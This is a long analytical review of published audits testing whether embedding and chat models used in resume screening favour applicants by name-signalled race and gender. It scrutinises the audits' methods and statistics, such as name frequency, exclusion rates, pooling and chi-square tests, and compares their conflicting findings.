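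The alternative is that the 85.1% partly reflects how common the names are. Earlier work on embeddings gives this some support. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets to train separate embeddings for 214 US metropolitan areas, then measured how much closer Black names were than White names to unpleasant words. Residents of areas with a stronger anti-Black association tended to show more implicit racial bias on a psychological test (a correlation of 0.23). Once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the relationship fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

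Van Loon and colleagues explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embedding training tends to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name can therefore end up near negative words even if nobody wrote anything negative about the people who have it. The study used an older type of model that gives each word a single fixed vector, and matching a resume to a job is a different task from sorting pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Still, it shows that an apparent racial association can come entirely from how rare a name is.

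In a more recent experiment, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five generative models sentences with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted better. One was a version of Mistral-7B, the family from which all three audited models come. For that model, a name's popularity had a larger effect than its association with White people (0.41 against 0.11 in log-odds, where zero means no effect). In four of the five models, popularity increased a name's chance of being chosen more than association with White people did. The comparison depends on how the researchers scaled the two measures, and they measured popularity by the number of babies given the name, which is only loosely related to its frequency in text. The order in which the two names appeared had a far larger effect than either popularity or association with White people.

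Name frequency can't fully explain these results. If it did, the racial gap should have been largest among women, because the White women's names were 20 times as common as the Black women's. But the models favoured White women in 13 tests and Black women in 7, while they favoured White men over Black men in all 27, even though the White men's names were only 5.5 times as common. The models also favoured Black women over Black men more often than the reverse, although the Black women's names were about a quarter as common. Something other than frequency must have disadvantaged Black men's names or helped Black women's.

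The matched experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency either. To find White names as rare as the Black ones, Wilson and Caliskan had to use Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest someone very old, and Timmy, Scotty and Donny, which are unusually informal for a resume. The women's list also includes Elmer, which is usually a man's name. The main list has some old-fashioned names, such as Harold and Milton, but also Sarah, Kevin and Luke. A model might well rank Timmy Williams below Kevin Williams because Timmy sounds informal, and that would help the Black names even if frequency had no effect.

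A regression predicting each name's average score from its race, gender, frequency and age would separate these influences better than comparing two lists. The frequencies overlap enough to make this feasible. Jackson is far more common than most of the White names, while Huey and Kristine are rarer than many of the Black ones. Without that analysis, the audit shows only that these models ranked resumes differently depending on the first name, and that with one plausible set of names the difference strongly favoured White applicants. It doesn't establish that the models preferred White applicants as such.

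### Resumes reduced to a name and a job title

Wilson and Caliskan also cut each resume down to a name and an occupation title, and concluded that shorter resumes lead to more biased outcomes. But for race, the share of significant tests barely rose, from 93.7% to 96.2%, a difference of about one test, and the direction of the bias became less consistent. White names were favored in 62.9% of tests on the shortened resumes and Black names in 33.3%, compared with 85.1% and 8.6% on full resumes.

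For gender, the share of significant tests rose from 63% to 85.2%. All six additional results favoured women's names, so the count went from 14 favouring men and 3 favouring women to 14 and 9. That rise does not show more bias against women. Wilson and Caliskan offer stronger evidence of increased bias in their finding that differences in selection rates grew for both race and gender. A name makes up a much larger share of a document with only a few words than of a full resume.

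Even so, some of the extra significant results would be expected even if race played no part. Without their contents, the resumes in an occupation are nearly interchangeable, and the chi-square test then usually shows a racial difference regardless. Applicants also don't send resumes with only a name and a title. Cutting the same resumes to half or a quarter of their length would better test whether short resumes put some applicants at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan list realistic variation in length as future work.

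### Do the models treat White men as the default?

Wilson and Caliskan argue that the models treat White and male identities as the default and other identities as departures from it. Their main evidence is that the models' preferences don't match the makeup of the workforce. The models favored women's names for miscellaneous engineers, 15.4% of whom are women, but not for human resources workers, 76.5% of whom are women. They favored Black names for teachers, 6.1% of whom are Black, but not for human resources workers, 14.7% of whom are Black, the highest share among the nine occupations. Wilson told the Tech Policy Lab, a research group at the university, that the models had no training specific to hiring, so general social biases appeared even in jobs not usually associated with White people and men.

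The gender figures are reasonable evidence against occupational stereotyping, since the share of women varies widely between the nine occupations. The race figures are weaker evidence because all nine occupations are more than 70% White. A model that had learned that most people in each job are White would behave much like one that treated White as the default regardless of the job.

The intersectional tests contradict the male half of the default argument, since women's names did at least as well as men's within each race. The matched names weigh against the White half. Danielle, Katie and Spencer are also White-associated names, so a general preference for White identity should have helped them. If the default is instead whatever appears most often in text, Katie could be less of a default than Sarah, but then the default is the same thing as the frequency effect.

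Later models do not all favor the same groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of language models that act as agents, made 34 comparisons, four of which remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. White men's names scored lowest in all four. The study used only 30 names and could not rule out an effect of name familiarity, so this opposite result is subject to the same uncertainty.

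### Stated limits and policy recommendations

Wilson and Caliskan acknowledge that names are a "reductive and incomplete" way to represent race and gender, and that their audit covered only two races, two genders and three models. They counted names in Dolma because the text used to train Mistral-7B is secret, so their frequencies are approximate. They also warn employers against assuming that deleting names would solve the problem, because other details, even word choice, can reveal group membership. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) supports this for gender. In tests of nine embedding models, removing explicit gender words from biographies did not fully remove information about gender.

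In their Brookings summary, Wilson and Caliskan call for mandatory audits with public results, more access to proprietary systems for independent auditors, and standardised test materials. They also want the law to recognise discrimination against combinations of identities, as California has done since 2024, and employers to tell applicants when they use AI and let them contest the result. The case for auditing combinations is strong because Black men and Black women fared so differently. Standardised materials would make audits easier to compare, but the results could still depend on which names were chosen, since a different choice of names reversed the finding in this audit.

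Wilson and Caliskan also oppose exempting systems that leave the final decision to a person, because people may go along with a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online, who each read five resumes at a time and picked three for interview. Without AI recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and favoured non-White candidates about as often when it recommended only non-White candidates. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions. But the researchers designed the four qualified candidates to be about equally good, so participants lost little by following the AI. A recruiter who could see that the AI had passed over a clearly better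 candidate might be less willing to follow it.

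## Commercial embedding models: how often a changed name removes a candidate

Wilson and Caliskan audited models that anyone can download, but employers and software vendors can also pay a company such as OpenAI to compute embeddings. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, tested four commercial models: the small and large versions of OpenAI's text-embedding-3, mistral-embed from Mistral, and embed-english-v3.0 from Cohere. When they changed the race or gender that a name signalled, nearly half of the resumes in the top five dropped out. But replacing a name with another that signalled the same race and gender had a similar effect, so the result doesn't straightforwardly measure racial preference. The paper is an earlier version of *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, which Seshadri and colleagues published in December 2025.

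### The resumes and the exclusion rate

To publish data without exposing anyone, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected real resumes through LinkedIn, Slack and X and gave them as examples to Command-R, a generative model from Cohere, which wrote 525 synthetic resumes. Their contacts work mostly in technology and academia, so the synthetic resumes are for jobs such as data analyst and firmware engineer. They added 1,175 resumes from Kaggle, which are less neatly formatted and cover fields such as construction and fitness. For each of 11 professions in each set, they chose seven LinkedIn job posts, 154 in all.

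The original resumes had no names. The researchers made four versions of each, for a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They took first names from lists of 100 per group, where Wilson and Caliskan had used 20, and again used the surname Williams.

The exclusion rate measures how often a resume that made the shortlist would have missed it after a small change, such as a new name:

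exclusion rate = (resumes in the original top n that rank below n after the change) ÷ (resumes in the original top n)

Suppose an employer shortlists five people, and the sixth-ranked resume, F, has a score of 0.648. An auditor changes the name on each of the top five resumes in turn, leaving the others unchanged.

| Resume | Original score | Original rank | Score with new name | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
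| A | 0.660 | 1 | 0.655 | 2 |
| B | 0.656 | 2 | 0.649 | 5 |
| C | 0.653 | 3 | 0.654 | 3 |
| D | 0.651 | 4 | 0.645 | 6 |
| E | 0.650 | 5 | 0.647 | 6 |

D and E fall below F, so the exclusion rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The new name lowers B's score by 0.007 and E's by only 0.003, yet B stays and E drops out. The rate therefore depends on how close together the scores are as well as on how much a name changes them. This probably explains why the exclusion rate was lower for the Kaggle resumes. For gender swaps, it averaged 25.47%, compared with 31.78% for the synthetic resumes, which Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe as more similar in content.

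The formula doesn't specify whether the other candidates keep their names when one candidate's name changes. The results imply that they do, because the exclusion rate for changing men's names to women's differs widely from the rate for the reverse change. If an auditor renamed the whole pool, both changes would compare the same two shortlists. Since each shortlist has five resumes, the same number would drop out in either direction, and the two rates would be equal.

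### Pooling and the top-share test

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran the top-share test, with four groups instead of two. Averaged over the four models, it flagged 3.66% of individual job posts. When they pooled the shortlists for each occupation's job posts, it flagged 30.68% of occupations. Cohere's model had the highest rates, at 6.90% of posts and 45.45% of occupations.

An invented example shows how pooling can do this. Four versions of each of the 525 synthetic resumes make a pool of 2,100, so a top-10% shortlist has 210 places, or 52.5 per group if the split is even. Suppose the groups get 60, 57, 49 and 44 places. Chi-square is then 3.1, below the cut-off of 7.8 for four groups. If all seven posts in the occupation produce the same counts, pooling them multiplies every count by seven and raises chi-square to 21.5. The shortlists now fail the test, although each group's share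 of the places is the same.

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant are therefore right that the metric's sensitivity explains much of the jump, but small gaps add up only if they favour the same group. If one post favoured White women and the next favoured Black men, the counts would tend to cancel out. The pooled failures suggest slight but fairly consistent biases within some occupations. This evidence is weaker than the larger sample implies, because all seven posts rank the same resumes under the same names.

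The 3.66% is not very reassuring either. It is below the 5% that chance alone would produce if shortlist places were independent, but versions of a strong resume tend to make the shortlist together, as in the University of Washington audit, so the test is hard to fail.

Counting which group had the most places shows a clearer pattern, and that pattern differs between the models. With Cohere's model, White women led in 37 of 77 job posts (48.05%) and Black men in 3. With Mistral's, White men led in 56 (72.73%) and White women in 4. If the models had no preference, each group would lead in about 19. A group can lead by a single resume, so these counts show the direction of a preference but not its size.

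### What a changed name did

Changing the name removed 45.75% of resumes from shortlists of five, averaged over the four models and over race and gender swaps. Race and gender swaps had similar effects. OpenAI's two models had the highest rates and Cohere's had the lowest. The rate fell as the shortlist grew, because a resume can slip several places on a longer list without leaving it, but it stayed above 12% for every model even with a shortlist of 100. The results for shortlists of 100 have little bearing on hiring, because the synthetic set has only about 25 resumes per profession and the competition for hundredth place is mostly between people from other professions.

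For all the OpenAI and Cohere models, changing a White name to a Black one excluded more resumes than the reverse, and so did changing a woman's name to a man's. By this measure, those models favored White names and women's names, while Mistral's favored Black names and men's names. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's excluded 63.28% of the top five synthetic resumes, while the reverse change excluded 27.93%.

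Mistral favored Black names overall, which seems to conflict with the finding that White men led in most of its shortlists. Both results could be true if Black women did better than White women by enough to outweigh White men's advantage over Black men, but the combined race figures can't confirm this.

Name frequency could again explain part of the racial difference. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant matched names by frequency when they swapped them within a group, but they don't report matching them when they swapped names between races.

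They also tested a stronger signal on the synthetic resumes. The prompt assigned Command-R a race and gender and asked for activities reflecting that identity, and the model added awards, volunteering and club memberships. Exclusion rose most for White-to-Black changes, by 16.41 percentage points, compared with 2.90 for Black-to-White changes. It rose by 9.35 points for changes from men to women and by 8.06 for changes from women to men.

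The racial asymmetry is striking, but the added text varied in more than race. In the published example, Latoya Williams mentors at Black Girls Code and belongs to a Black students' association, while Heather Williams mentors at Girls Who Code and belongs to a women's business society. Only Latoya's activities mention race. A model could score Latoya lower because it has learned to rank Black applicants lower, or because her resume contains more words unrelated to the job post. Testing a version of Heather's resume with memberships just as specific and irrelevant, such as a Polish students' association, would help separate these explanations.

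### Same-group names, typos and line breaks

In the audit's most informative experiment, a control, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant replaced each name with another from the same group that was about as common in the Pile, a large public text collection. A White woman's resume got another White woman's name. The exclusion rates were "highly similar" to those for race and gender swaps. In the version published in December, Seshadri and colleagues write slightly more cautiously that retrieval models "can show" comparable sensitivity to demographic and non-demographic changes.

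They also tested changes that shouldn't affect anyone's suitability, keeping the names the same. In one test they replaced 10 random characters with those on neighbouring keys to imitate typos, and in another they replaced every line break with a space. Most models were less sensitive to these changes than to changed names, but Mistral's excluded 72.76% of the top five when only the line breaks changed. Averaged over all models and shortlist lengths, removing line breaks excluded 27.98% of the synthetic resumes and 15.35% of the Kaggle ones.

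The line-break test is a looser comparison than swapping same-group names because it alters the layout of the whole document rather than one word. It also always removes formatting, so Mistral's model may be consistently scoring unformatted text lower rather than showing random instability. If an employer's software removed the line breaks from every resume, much of the effect could disappear.

If replacing Emily with Claire, a name from the same group, removes about as many candidates as replacing Emily with Latoya, then the 45.75% is not the share of candidates who lose their place because of race or gender. Any model that responds to names at all will exclude some candidates when their names change. A resume near the cut-off is often there partly because its current name happens to raise its score, so a different name will tend to lower it.

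But the control doesn't rule out racial preference, because the headline figure averages both directions of change. The hypothetical rates below show how averaging can hide a preference.

| Model | White to Black | Black to White | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, no preference | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Unstable, prefers White names | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| Fairly stable, prefers White names | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20 points |

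The first two models have the same average, and same-group swaps could well exclude about 45% of candidates for both, so only the difference between the two directions shows the preference. In Mistral's actual gender results, for example, the two rates average 45.6%, almost exactly the overall average for the four models, but are 35 points apart.

The commercial models are therefore unstable, and their results also favor some groups, though the size of the racial effect is less certain than its existence. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that instability still leads to disparate outcomes. That needs some qualification. Purely random instability is unfair to an individual who loses an interview over a line break, but it would affect each group about equally, so it wouldn't lower one group's overall selection rate.

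To separate the two, an auditor can compare White-to-Black changes with White-to-White changes, and Black-to-White with Black-to-Black. It also helps to record how far every resume moves and in which direction, since the exclusion rate counts only those that fall off the list. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, do this for gendered wording in 11 openly available embedding models. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of the same freelancer profiles, ranked each version against about 4,000 profiles, and used three measures:

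- Overlap is the number of cases in which both versions reach the top 10, divided by the number in which at least one does.
- Average shift is the number of places between the two versions, whichever one ranks higher.
- Direction runs from −1, when every shift favours the masculine version, to +1, when every shift favours the feminine one. Larger shifts count for more.

| Model and language | Overlap | Average shift | Direction |
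|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed (m), French | 0.62 | 162 places | −0.03 |
| E5 (base), French | 0.20 | 525 places | −0.99 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B), English | 1.00 | 0.46 places | +0.98 |

Arctic Embed is unstable in French but favours neither gender. E5 is unstable and nearly always favours the masculine version. When Qwen3 treats the two versions differently in English, it almost always favours the feminine one, but by too little to change the top 10. An exclusion rate averaged over both directions would make Arctic Embed and E5 appear to differ only in severity.

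### Summaries of the remaining candidates

Once a search has produced a shortlist, a generative model can summarise each resume for the recruiter. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this step with GPT-4o, Command-R and Mixtral 8x7B. They compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity and how favourably they portrayed the candidate. For each measure, they tested whether the average difference between matched summaries was larger than chance would explain. Race made a significant difference in nearly 10% of these tests and gender in about 1%. When only names were changed, Mixtral 8x7B had the highest rate, at 15.62% for race and 1.56% for gender.

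In their abstract, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe the 10% as a share of summaries. They also write that in the worst case, with names and activities both changed, about 20% of the remaining candidates would get a less favourable description. But they counted tests of averages, not summaries or candidates, and their measure shows only that a difference exists, not which group it favours.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied the same step with nearly a million summaries from four models. Each summary had three sentences of fact and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same. The assessments usually did too, but occasionally changed a lot. For one chief executive's resume, the summary under an Asian woman's name credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", while the one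 under a Black man's name simply listed "staff management".

Nghiem and colleagues then had two language models score applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the full resumes, scores differed systematically by race and gender. When they read only the assessment sentences, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between groups, but individual scores became less stable, which comparing group averages alone would not reveal. Scores for the eight versions of an applicant differed by two or more points in 14.0% of cases, up from 5.4% with full resumes. The figure was 5.9% with complete summaries, so including the facts removed most of the extra instability.

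Much of this instability also appeared without a name change. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a name swap caused an unusually large change in the assessment's wording, rerunning the model with the same name also caused one. Nghiem and colleagues found that swapping names within a race was less likely to produce large changes than swapping names across races, which they take as evidence that the demographic contrast matters. But their cross-race swaps changed both the first name and the surname, while their same-race swaps changed only the first name. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant avoided this problem by using the surname Williams throughout.

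### Race in the 2026 audits

Evidence on race in current embedding models is thin because recent audits mostly vary something else. Jouanneau and colleagues changed only grammatical gender and left names and ethnicity to future work. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, varied gender, age, place of residence, language and signs of disability, but not race. They distinguish shifts that affect everyone from shifts that put one group at a disadvantage. In their example, even the neutral baseline produced a borderline warning, so a warning doesn't always involve a demographic group.

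*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* includes the same two OpenAI models that Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, but it covers only gender. Its dataset also has scores with a deliberate ethnic bias, which the study did not use. The 2026 paper by Wilson and colleagues covers race, but it uses data from the three models in the 2024 audit.

There also appears to be no published audit that changes names to test a resume reranker for racial preference. A reranker takes the initial list from a search and reassesses each document's relevance, and some newer ones write out their reasoning before judging (*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, 2026). In resume screening, a reranker could undo the embedding model's preference or add one of its own, and an audit of the embedding model alone can't show whether it does either.

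The closest current evidence comes from *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), which reused 572 of the Kaggle resumes and the exclusion rate but tested different kinds of model. Two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are generative. All four scored resumes from 0 to 100 on the same criteria, such as required skills and experience. The researchers added a name to each unnamed resume, and also scored the unnamed resumes seven times to measure how much the shortlists changed when the resumes stayed the same.

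| Model | Excluded from top 5 with a White name | Excluded from top 5 with a Black name | Score with a Black name minus score with a White name | Change in top 5 from reruns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 8.2% | 3.6% | +0.24 | 2.9% |
| Laya | 18.6% | 22.5% | −0.07 | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.6% | 34.5% | −0.02 | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.2% | 6.5% | +0.03 | 18.3% |

JEV slightly favoured Black names and Laya slightly favoured White ones. Both score differences are statistically significant, but each is less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. For the GPT-6 models, any racial difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists appear to change more when nothing is altered than when a name is added, perhaps partly because the two measures treat ties for fifth place differently. Small gaps between the columns reporting these measures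 therefore mean little.

Reruns aren't a sufficient control for embedding models. Laya gave identical results in every rerun, yet adding a single line with a White name excluded 18.6% of its top five. Any embedding model that returns the same vector for the same text would also look stable in reruns, however sensitive it was to names. Swapping names within the same racial group would reveal that sensitivity. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names each for the White and Black groups, and their significance tests account for the choice of resumes but not the choice of names. JEV's lower exclusion rate for Black names is based on 4 exclusions out of 110, compared with 9 out of 110, and a different pair of names could reverse the result.

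## The first audits of chat models: three designs and three different answers

In 2024, three groups tested the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors for racial preference and got different results. Reporters at Bloomberg found that GPT-3.5 ranked Black-associated names first less often than other names for some jobs. Economists at the University of Hong Kong found that GPT-3.5 scored Black men lower than White men, but Black women higher than White women. A third group found that GPT-3.5 and most of the other models it tested rated Black applicants slightly higher than White ones.

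Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The disagreement between the studies is still instructive because they all included GPT-3.5, so differences between companies' models can't explain it.

### Bloomberg: counting who comes first

Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti of Bloomberg tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four real job postings from Fortune 500 companies, for a financial analyst, a software engineer, a human resources specialist and a retail manager. For each job, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical resumes with the same education, years of experience and last job title. They gave each resume a name from a different group (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women), shuffled the order and asked the model to rank all eight. They repeated this 1,000 times per job, drawing new names from lists of 100 per group.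 Each name would have appeared in only about ten rankings per job, so a single unusual name would have had little effect on the results.

Their outcome was the first-place share:

first-place share = (rankings in which a group's resume came first) ÷ (all rankings)

With eight groups, a model unaffected by names would rank each group first about 12.5% of the time, or 125 times in 1,000. An auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its first-place share by the share of the group ranked first most often.

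*Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, an Online Journalism Awards entry about Bloomberg's investigation, reports that GPT ranked Asian women first for the financial analyst job more than twice as often as Black men. That is an impact ratio below 0.5. The groups GPT favored depended on the job. For the human resources role, GPT seldom ranked men's names first and chose Hispanic women nearly twice as often as any group of men. For the software engineer job, it ranked Black women first 11% of the time, which Bloomberg described as 36% less often than the best-performing group.

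The four-fifths rule is a poor guide here because some group always comes last, even when the choice is random. If a model picked its winner at random 1,000 times, the least-chosen of the eight groups would win about 109 times on average and the most-chosen about 141 times, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio would fall below the rule's 0.8 threshold in roughly two out of three such experiments.

Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, which runs practice interviews for software engineers, checked Bloomberg's published counts for statistical significance. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* reports p-values from a chi-square test across all eight groups. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce counts at least this uneven, and the usual cut-off for significance is 0.05.

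| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Human resources specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Lerner concludes that Bloomberg's data contain no evidence of racial bias, and the article's full title declares that ChatGPT isn't racist. The table doesn't support that. GPT-3.5 was far from even-handed for two of the four jobs, as Lerner acknowledges further down. The re-analysis does show that Bloomberg's claims about software engineers and about GPT-4 went beyond its data. (Lerner gives two different p-values for GPT-4 and software engineers, 0.17 and 0.24, but neither is significant.)

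Bloomberg's software engineer figures are also hard to reconcile with Lerner's. If 11% is 36% less than the best group's share, that group came first about 17% of the time, or 172 times in 1,000. A share that high would by itself make the result statistically significant, yet Lerner's p-value is 0.47. A best share of about 15% would fit the p-value much better. Since 15% is 36% more than 11%, someone may have reported "36% more" as "36% less".

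The chi-square test combines race and gender, so a preference for women of every race would also produce a significant result, which could explain much of the result for the human resources job. The test can also miss a penalty that falls on one group. If GPT ranked Black women first too rarely and the other seven groups shared the difference equally, Black women would have to drop from 125 first places to about 85 before the result was significant. In a test comparing Black women with everyone else, a drop to 104 would be significant.

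Lerner concedes that 10,000 rankings might have revealed a bias that 1,000 did not, but argues that GPT was still less biased than human recruiters. By Lerner's calculation, Black candidates' share of first places in Bloomberg's data was 1.5 percentage points below chance, compared with the 2.1-point gap in contact rates that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. But the two figures have different baselines. Falling 1.5 points below the 12.5% expected by chance means losing 12% of first places, whereas Black applicants in the human experiment lost about 8% of their contacts.

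First-place share also leaves out most of each ranking. If an employer interviews the top four of eight applicants, the cutoff falls between fourth and fifth place, and a group that rarely ranks first could still get interviews as often as any other.

### Hong Kong: 361,000 resumes, one score at a time

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score resumes from 0 to 100, one at a time. They generated about 361,000 resumes for 20 entry-level jobs by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, and gave each resume a randomly chosen name that signalled race and gender. With so many resumes, and with names and qualifications assigned at random, the groups should be equally qualified on average, so any difference in average score should come from the names. Most later audits instead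 score the same resume under several names.

They also worked out what the scores would mean if an employer hired every applicant who scored at least 80, about 35% of them.

| Group | Average score compared with White men | Chance of reaching 80 compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

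GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 can come from larger drops in a few scores rather than a slight change in every score. If all scores were multiples of five, an average penalty of 0.3 would be equivalent to 6% of Black men's resumes scoring five points lower and the rest staying the same, with some of those drops crossing the 80-point line.

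For men, the callback gap at that cut-off is +1.4 points, a little smaller than the 2.1 points in the human baseline. For women it is −0.3 points, a slight preference for Black women. If the four groups are about equally large, roughly 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would reach 80. That is an impact ratio of about 0.91, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so an auditor applying the rule would not flag the result.

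The racial difference nearly disappears when men and women are averaged together. Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men. The average of these differences is a 0.074-point penalty for Black names, which is not statistically significant at the usual level. Black men also did worst in Wilson and Caliskan's tests of embedding models.

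An and colleagues' result held for jobs with many Black workers and for jobs with few. It also held when they added a full job posting to their very short prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. They then repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples of 72,000 resumes, each a fifth of the data, and got similar results every time. That is good evidence that a few unusual resumes weren't responsible, but it is a weak test of whether the result depends on the names chosen, because each subsample would contain practically every name on the list.

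The penalty for Black men was smaller, and the advantage for women larger, among applicants in California and New York than among those in Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues propose that the model may be responding to each state's politics, but they call the evidence only suggestive because the study covered five states and the prompt contained no political information.

*PNAS Nexus* published an expanded version in 2025 that added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. An and colleagues summarise it in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). All five models scored women higher. The summary is inconsistent about Black men, attributing the penalty to most of the models in one passage and to all five in another.

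The summary also estimates that such scoring could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 White women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force. These figures scale up one model's results at one cut-off, and each measures a difference from White men, not the number of jobs won or lost. If the number of openings is fixed, employers can't hire a million more women without hiring fewer men, so White men would be affected too.

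### Texas: real applications for teaching jobs

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real job applications. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas public school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included both a resume and a recorded video interview. Of these applicants, 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic.

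For each application, the model received a job description, the resume and an interview transcript. It had to write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rate professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and then give an overall hiring rating on the same scale. Gaebler and colleagues analysed the overall rating.

The first comparison used the real applicants, with their names unchanged. When the cut-off was a GPT-3.5 score of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. At a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and at 3 there was hardly any difference. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications.

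The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", and removed references to husbands, wives and ethnic background. They also replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, so that a historically Black college couldn't reveal the applicant's race. They took the names from North Carolina voter records, using 20 pairs of first name and surname per group.

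Gaebler and colleagues then asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended group, in most cases more than 90% of the time. Drawing names from voter records doesn't by itself guarantee that models will associate them with the intended group.

All eight models rated women higher than men. Most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, with smaller differences for the two models from the French company Mistral. The differences Gaebler and colleagues plot are at most about 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve and about a third of applicants scored above a cut-off, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would change that share by roughly 3 or 4 percentage points.

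The researchers called these disparities moderate. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), also describes the models as "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* extends the test to 11 models and finds that hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs. These differences are about the same size as the gap Kline and colleagues measured in human decisions, but in the opposite direction.

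Of the three audits, the one by Gaebler and colleagues did the most to check whether its design had produced the result. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the prompt, without the written summary, with the resume alone, and with an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They also moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the model was favouring minority teachers because the Texas district is so diverse. The pattern persisted each time. When they re-analysed the results to account for the effect of each name, the racial differences barely changed.

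Two features of the data could still have affected the size of the result. First, the interview transcripts keep each applicant's own way of speaking, and Gaebler and colleagues found that software could predict race quite accurately even from applications without names, pronouns or colleges. A Black applicant's interview under a White-associated name therefore gives the model conflicting cues about race, which might weaken the effect of the name. Second, Mixtral 8x7B failed to produce a usable rating for 25.7% of applications. Its failure rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, and 6.3 points higher for Asian applicants than for White applicants. An analysis of ratings leaves these failures out, but an employer's software might drop the applicant.

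Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to reduce bias. If the adjustment overcorrects, the model favours the groups it was supposed to stop disadvantaging. They did not test this hypothesis. An and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, and overcorrection would fit the higher scores for women in both studies. But it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 would overcorrect for Black women and leave a penalty for Black men.

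### Comparing versions: smaller effects in newer models

If post-training determines how a model treats names, results should change from one version to the next. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models from four families: Meta's LLaMA, Mistral, Yi and OpenAI's GPT. For each of 40 occupations, they took ten real pairs of a resume and a job description, half of them good matches, and made 80 variations of each pair by changing names and colleges. The models scored how well each resume matched the job description from 1 to 10.

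To measure the effect of race, Iso and colleagues fitted a linear regression with an L1 penalty, often called a lasso. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make its prediction errors as small as possible. A lasso minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. In the simplest case, a penalty that takes 0.05 off each coefficient would turn an effect of 0.12 into 0.07 and an effect of 0.04 into 0. Iso and colleagues counted a model as biased in an occupation if a coefficient for race or gender survived.

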